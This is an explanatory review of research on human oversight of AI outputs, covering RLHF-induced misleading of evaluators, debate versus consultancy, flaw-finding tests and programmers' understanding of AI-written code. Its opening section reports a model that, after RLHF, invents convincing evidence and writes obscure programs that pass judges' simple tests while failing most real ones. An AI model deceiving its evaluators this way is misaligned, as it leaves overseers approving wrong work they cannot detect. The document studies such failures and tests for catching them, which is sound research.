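Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how RLHF affects people's verdicts on a model's work. Thirty-five people with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes to check the model's answer to a question about a long passage, along with its argument for the answer. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to check a program it had written, and could run the program on their own test cases. Both groups judged the model's work from before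 and after RLHF, without knowing which version they were seeing.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences between chatbots | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

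After the training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more answers, but the answers were hardly more often correct. In the first row of the table, the judges ended up doing worse than chance. For programming, Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train on. Their judges tended to check programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available.

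The trained model was better at making wrong answers look right. Before training, its arguments sometimes began by supporting answer A and ended by supporting B, which judges noticed. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. Its wrong programs also became harder to read, so judges stopped trying to follow the logic and relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the judge's tests but only 27% of the full set. The program written by the model before training passed 58% of the full set but failed the judge's first test.

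Wen and colleagues asked only how confident people were that each answer was correct, so we can't tell how well the misled judges understood what they read. Someone fooled by an invented statistic could probably restate the argument perfectly and say what follows from it, and so would pass a restating test. But a judge who couldn't follow a program's code would struggle to predict what it prints for a given input before running it. A prediction test might therefore have revealed that the judge had based their approval on a handful of test cases.

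The models were small and from 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness doesn't explain the result.

### Debate, and a harder comparison

In a *debate*, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate with both people and language models as judges. They compared it with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Judges were more accurate with debate. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues add in *Confirmation bias* (2025) that judges in Khan's experiments agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate.

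Consultancy is a weak baseline because nobody would choose an assistant that argues for the wrong answer half the time. In *open consultancy*, the AI argues for whichever answer it prefers, as an ordinary assistant does. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues used language models as judges and found no consistent overall advantage for debate over open consultancy, although debate helped when the AI's preferred answer was wrong. When Recchia and colleagues wrote, they knew of no published experiment with human judges and a leading model in which debate or a similar method had outperformed open consultancy.

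Debate experiments also score judges on whether they pick the right side. A judge who does may have followed both arguments, or may have noticed only that one side avoided a question.

### Two studies of simple help

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments on whether simple kinds of help improve on open consultancy. In the first, 192 people answered four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. People answered once, discussed the question with a version of GPT-3.5, and then answered again. The researchers gave each person three questions that a model had already answered correctly and one that it had got wrong, but told people only that the assistant was right most of the time. Half the participants also read an argument for each answer before the discussion.

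People were right 55% of the time before the discussion and 71% afterwards. Copying the model's original answers would have given them 75%. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. But when the model's original answer was wrong, people who had read both arguments did better than those who hadn't. This analysis wasn't planned in advance, so it needs repeating.

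The model's original answer was wrong in 192 cases, and people got 72 of them right. Recchia and colleagues read those conversations to find out how.

| How the person came to give the right answer | Cases |
|---|---|
| They drew out contradictions, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both | 40 |
| The model argued for the right answer this time | 20 |
| They learned nothing useful | 6 |
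| They apparently meant to choose the other answer | 4 |
| They asked an outside source, against the rules | 1 |
| They already knew | 1 |

All 72 got the same mark. Only the first row involves much checking of the model, and even there some people may have learned only that it was unreliable. When there are two possible answers, a person who stops trusting the model can pick the answer it didn't give and be right without knowing why.

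The second experiment gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in Britain each judged 48 questions. They read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which were right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. Half also got a list GPT-4 had written of things to look up. For example, one question asked which of two Lojban sentences meant "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The sentences differed in one verb, and the list suggested looking up both verbs.

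People with the list of suggestions scored 73% and people without it 74%. In the first wave of 67 participants, the list seemed to lower scores slightly. In the second wave of 39, when the researchers paid an extra $15 for each correct answer, the list made no difference. One reason may be that the lists weren't very good, since experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help.

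Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing AI answers and averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, though two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answer holds good researchers back, but seeing it evidently didn't help the average person much.

Research also raised people's confidence in the AI's wrong answers, though by less than it raised their confidence in right ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe. For example, an AI's answer to a legal question might define a term correctly and then misapply it. A person who looks up the definition finds that it is correct and trusts the conclusion more. That person could pass a restating test on the definition and still approve the wrong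 answer.

### Knowing what the model doesn't

In an earlier, more encouraging experiment, Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022) gave people one set of questions on factual knowledge and another on reading comprehension. People who could question a language model did better than either people or the model alone, and Bowman's team suggested that they succeeded partly by cross-examining the model.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on the factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages on average (4.5) than people who answered incorrectly (5.6). In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examining the model had led people to the right answers, one might expect those who answered correctly to have sent more messages. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the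 model's answer to the rest.

A made-up example shows how well this can work. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of two-choice questions and guesses the rest, scoring 65% on average. The model is 75% accurate both on the questions the person knows and on the ones they don't. If the person answers the 30% they know and copies the model on the other 70%, they score 30% + 0.7 × 75% = 82.5%, which beats the model even though they never evaluated anything it said. But if a later model is still 75% accurate and gets right everything the person knows, the same strategy scores 75%, no better than the model alone.

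The evidence for this explanation is indirect. People probably ask the model more about questions they find hard, and they would get more of those wrong however well they questioned it. The explanation also doesn't fit the reading questions, where the number of messages had no clear relationship with accuracy. Whether or not the explanation is right, an experiment meant to measure how well people evaluate an AI has to use questions they can't already answer, as Recchia and colleagues tried to do.

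### Naming the flaw

A person can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason. Suppose an AI tells two pharmacists that drug A blocks the enzyme that clears drug B, so patients who lack the enzyme need an especially large cut in their dose of B when they start taking A. The conclusion is wrong because A has nothing to block in those patients. One pharmacist rejects the advice for that reason. The other rejects it because they think A boosts the enzyme, so they will also reject good advice about patients who have the enzyme.

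In *FindTheFlaws* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues argue that oversight experiments should check whether judges find the real problem. Judges may have picked up a habit that happens to give the right verdicts, such as distrusting long answers. Without this check, researchers can't be confident that a method that works on today's questions will work on harder ones.

Naming the flaw in a solution is a third test, besides restating and predicting. A person can pass the other two even if the claim is false, but to name a flaw they have to compare the steps with one another and with what they know. Naming the flaw is also harder to do by luck than judging whether a solution is correct. Someone who accepts or rejects solutions at random is right half the time, but picking a step at random from a flawed ten-step solution finds the bad one only one time in ten.

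To make such tests possible, Recchia and colleagues assembled solutions to difficult problems in medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and Lojban. Experts had marked any flaws in them. Some were mistakes that language models had made on their own, and others came from experts or from models that the researchers had told to introduce an error.

The judges in the main experiment were AI models, which said whether each solution was correct and, if not, what was wrong with it. Another language model then decided whether they had named the same flaw as the expert. The table compares the best model with human experts on five of the sets. Verdicts have an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a judge accepts most of the correct solutions and few of the flawed ones. The scores for naming the flaw are percentages of the flawed items.

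| Material | Verdict, best model | Verdict, experts | Flaw named, best model | Flaw named, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| Arguments about programs | 0.97 | 0.89 | 77% | 60% |
| Law | 0.90 | 0.91 | 82% | 59% |
| Lojban | 0.90 | 0.92 | 87% | 87% |
| Surgery | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |

The two kinds of score use different scales, so the gap between them doesn't measure how often judges were right for the wrong reason. Comparing models is more informative. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o gave about as many correct verdicts as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini but was worse at naming the flaws, a difference that verdicts alone would not have shown.

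The human figures are rough. The medical row, for example, comes from a single clinician. Experts also describe mistakes in different ways and may point to a real problem that isn't in the answer key, so some of their responses marked as failures are probably correct.

The hardest set contained arguments that were right about whether a program worked but wrong about the reason. Human experts correctly explained the error in only 26% of these arguments, and the models also did much worse than usual. A bad step seems easier to find when the conclusion is wrong, because the reader has a reason to keep looking.

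People can also have a good reason to reject a solution without finding the flaw. If an AI's calculation gives a negative dose, a pharmacist should reject it even if they can't find the arithmetic error. An examiner should therefore ask for the reason and accept any that justifies the rejection. The examiner also has to know where the flaws are, which is possible with planted errors but not with a new claim that nobody has checked. An employer could occasionally plant errors in an overseer's normal work, among plenty of sound answers so that the overseer can't pass by finding fault with everything.

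### Programmers who use AI

Many programmers now have to approve code that an AI wrote for them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how well programmers understood their work after using an AI to learn something new. They gave 52 programmers, mostly junior, 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, a library none of them had used for writing Python programs that do several things at once. Half could ask an AI assistant, which would write the whole solution on request. Everyone knew there would be a quiz afterward, which they took without AI.

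The group with AI finished in about 23 minutes and the other group in about 25, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthropic, the AI company that published the study, reports that the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. Someone who looked only at the finished tasks would have missed this gap, which was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill an overseer of AI-written code most needs.

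Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted most of the people who had AI by how they used it.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
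| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started alone, then handed over more and more | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The people in the first and fourth rows worked in nearly the same way, except that those in the first row then questioned the AI about what it had written. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own methods, the most curious or capable programmers may have asked more questions. The quiz came straight after the task, so it may not reflect what people would remember a month later.

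Other experiments have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took a supervised test without AI. Those who had access to an AI assistant beforehand scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't. The gains were concentrated among people who had used it to explain concepts. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people did better on logic puzzles with AI help than they did later without it. An employer who judges overseers by work they do with AI could therefore overestimate how well they would do without it.

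Programmers report similar problems. In a survey for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64% named reduced understanding of AI-written code as a challenge. Respondents to *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said that when they used AI, they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. In interviews for the first study, 19 of 20 programmers said they made sure they understood unfamiliar work before handing it to an AI. But 15 of them did so by asking an AI to explain it, and one had built a project and could check its behaviour but not its code.

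### Questions about one's own code

A company could require programmers to answer questions about AI-written code before approving it, but every piece of code needs its own questions. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the questions.

They asked 54 computer science students to build a web page for a game like noughts and crosses. Half the students worked with an *agent*, an AI that edits the code directly, and half with a chatbot that gave only short, general examples. Each student then answered 12 questions about their own code, mostly from memory. Balepur and colleagues hadn't told them to expect any. The questions covered three things:

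- **Recall:** which elements the code contained, and which of two equivalent pieces of code was in it.
- **Purpose:** what a given piece of code was for.
- **Change:** what the page would do if someone altered the code in a stated way.

The recall questions resemble a test of verbatim repetition. The questions about purpose are close to a restating test in which the person picks the right meaning, and the questions about changes are a prediction test. To check that the wording didn't give the answers away, Balepur and colleagues had two students answer sample recall questions without seeing the code. The students got 38% right, below the 50% expected from guessing.

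Students who used the agent built more accurate pages in less time, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. They did worse on both kinds of recall question and on questions about the code's purpose, but not clearly worse on questions about changes. It would be odd if students who didn't know what their code was for could predict what it would do as well as the others. Each student got only three questions about changes, so the test may have been too short to show a difference.

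The seven students who accepted the agent's edits one file at a time scored an average of 78%, while the six who accepted edits automatically by typing their next request averaged 62%. The first group already knew more about web programming, so reviewing file by file may not be why they scored higher.

Finally, the students had 20 minutes to add features to their pages, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. The two groups did about equally well, because students who had used the agent started from better code but understood it less. When Balepur and colleagues allowed for the quality of the starting code and students' earlier knowledge, those who had answered more questions correctly also extended their code more accurately, so the short test of understanding helped predict later performance.

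### From test scores to decisions

None of the experiments in this section checked whether people who did well on a restating or prediction test of an AI's claim made better decisions about accepting it. Balepur and colleagues came closest, but they measured how well students could extend code, such as by adding a reset button, not whether they would have caught a mistake in it. Wen and colleagues measured decisions but not understanding, and Shen and Tamkin did the reverse.

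A study could use methods from these experiments to test both whether overseers understand an AI's explanation and whether they catch its errors. Overseers would read the explanation, restate it and answer a few transfer questions. They would then approve or reject a series of the AI's answers, half of them wrong, and say what was wrong with each one they rejected. The researchers would compare each person's test scores with the number of errors they caught, controlling for prior knowledge of the subject. If the correlation were 0.3, a study of about 85 people would have an 80% chance of detecting it. Each person would need to judge a few dozen answers to limit the effect of luck.

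The second wave of Recchia and colleagues' freelancer experiment may already have produced useful data. It required all 39 people to write a few sentences on how they reached each verdict. GPT-4 was wrong on about 12 of each person's 48 questions, so they wrote roughly 470 explanations for accepting or rejecting a wrong answer. Experts could check whether each person had found the real mistake, then count how many of the correct rejections came from people who knew what was wrong.
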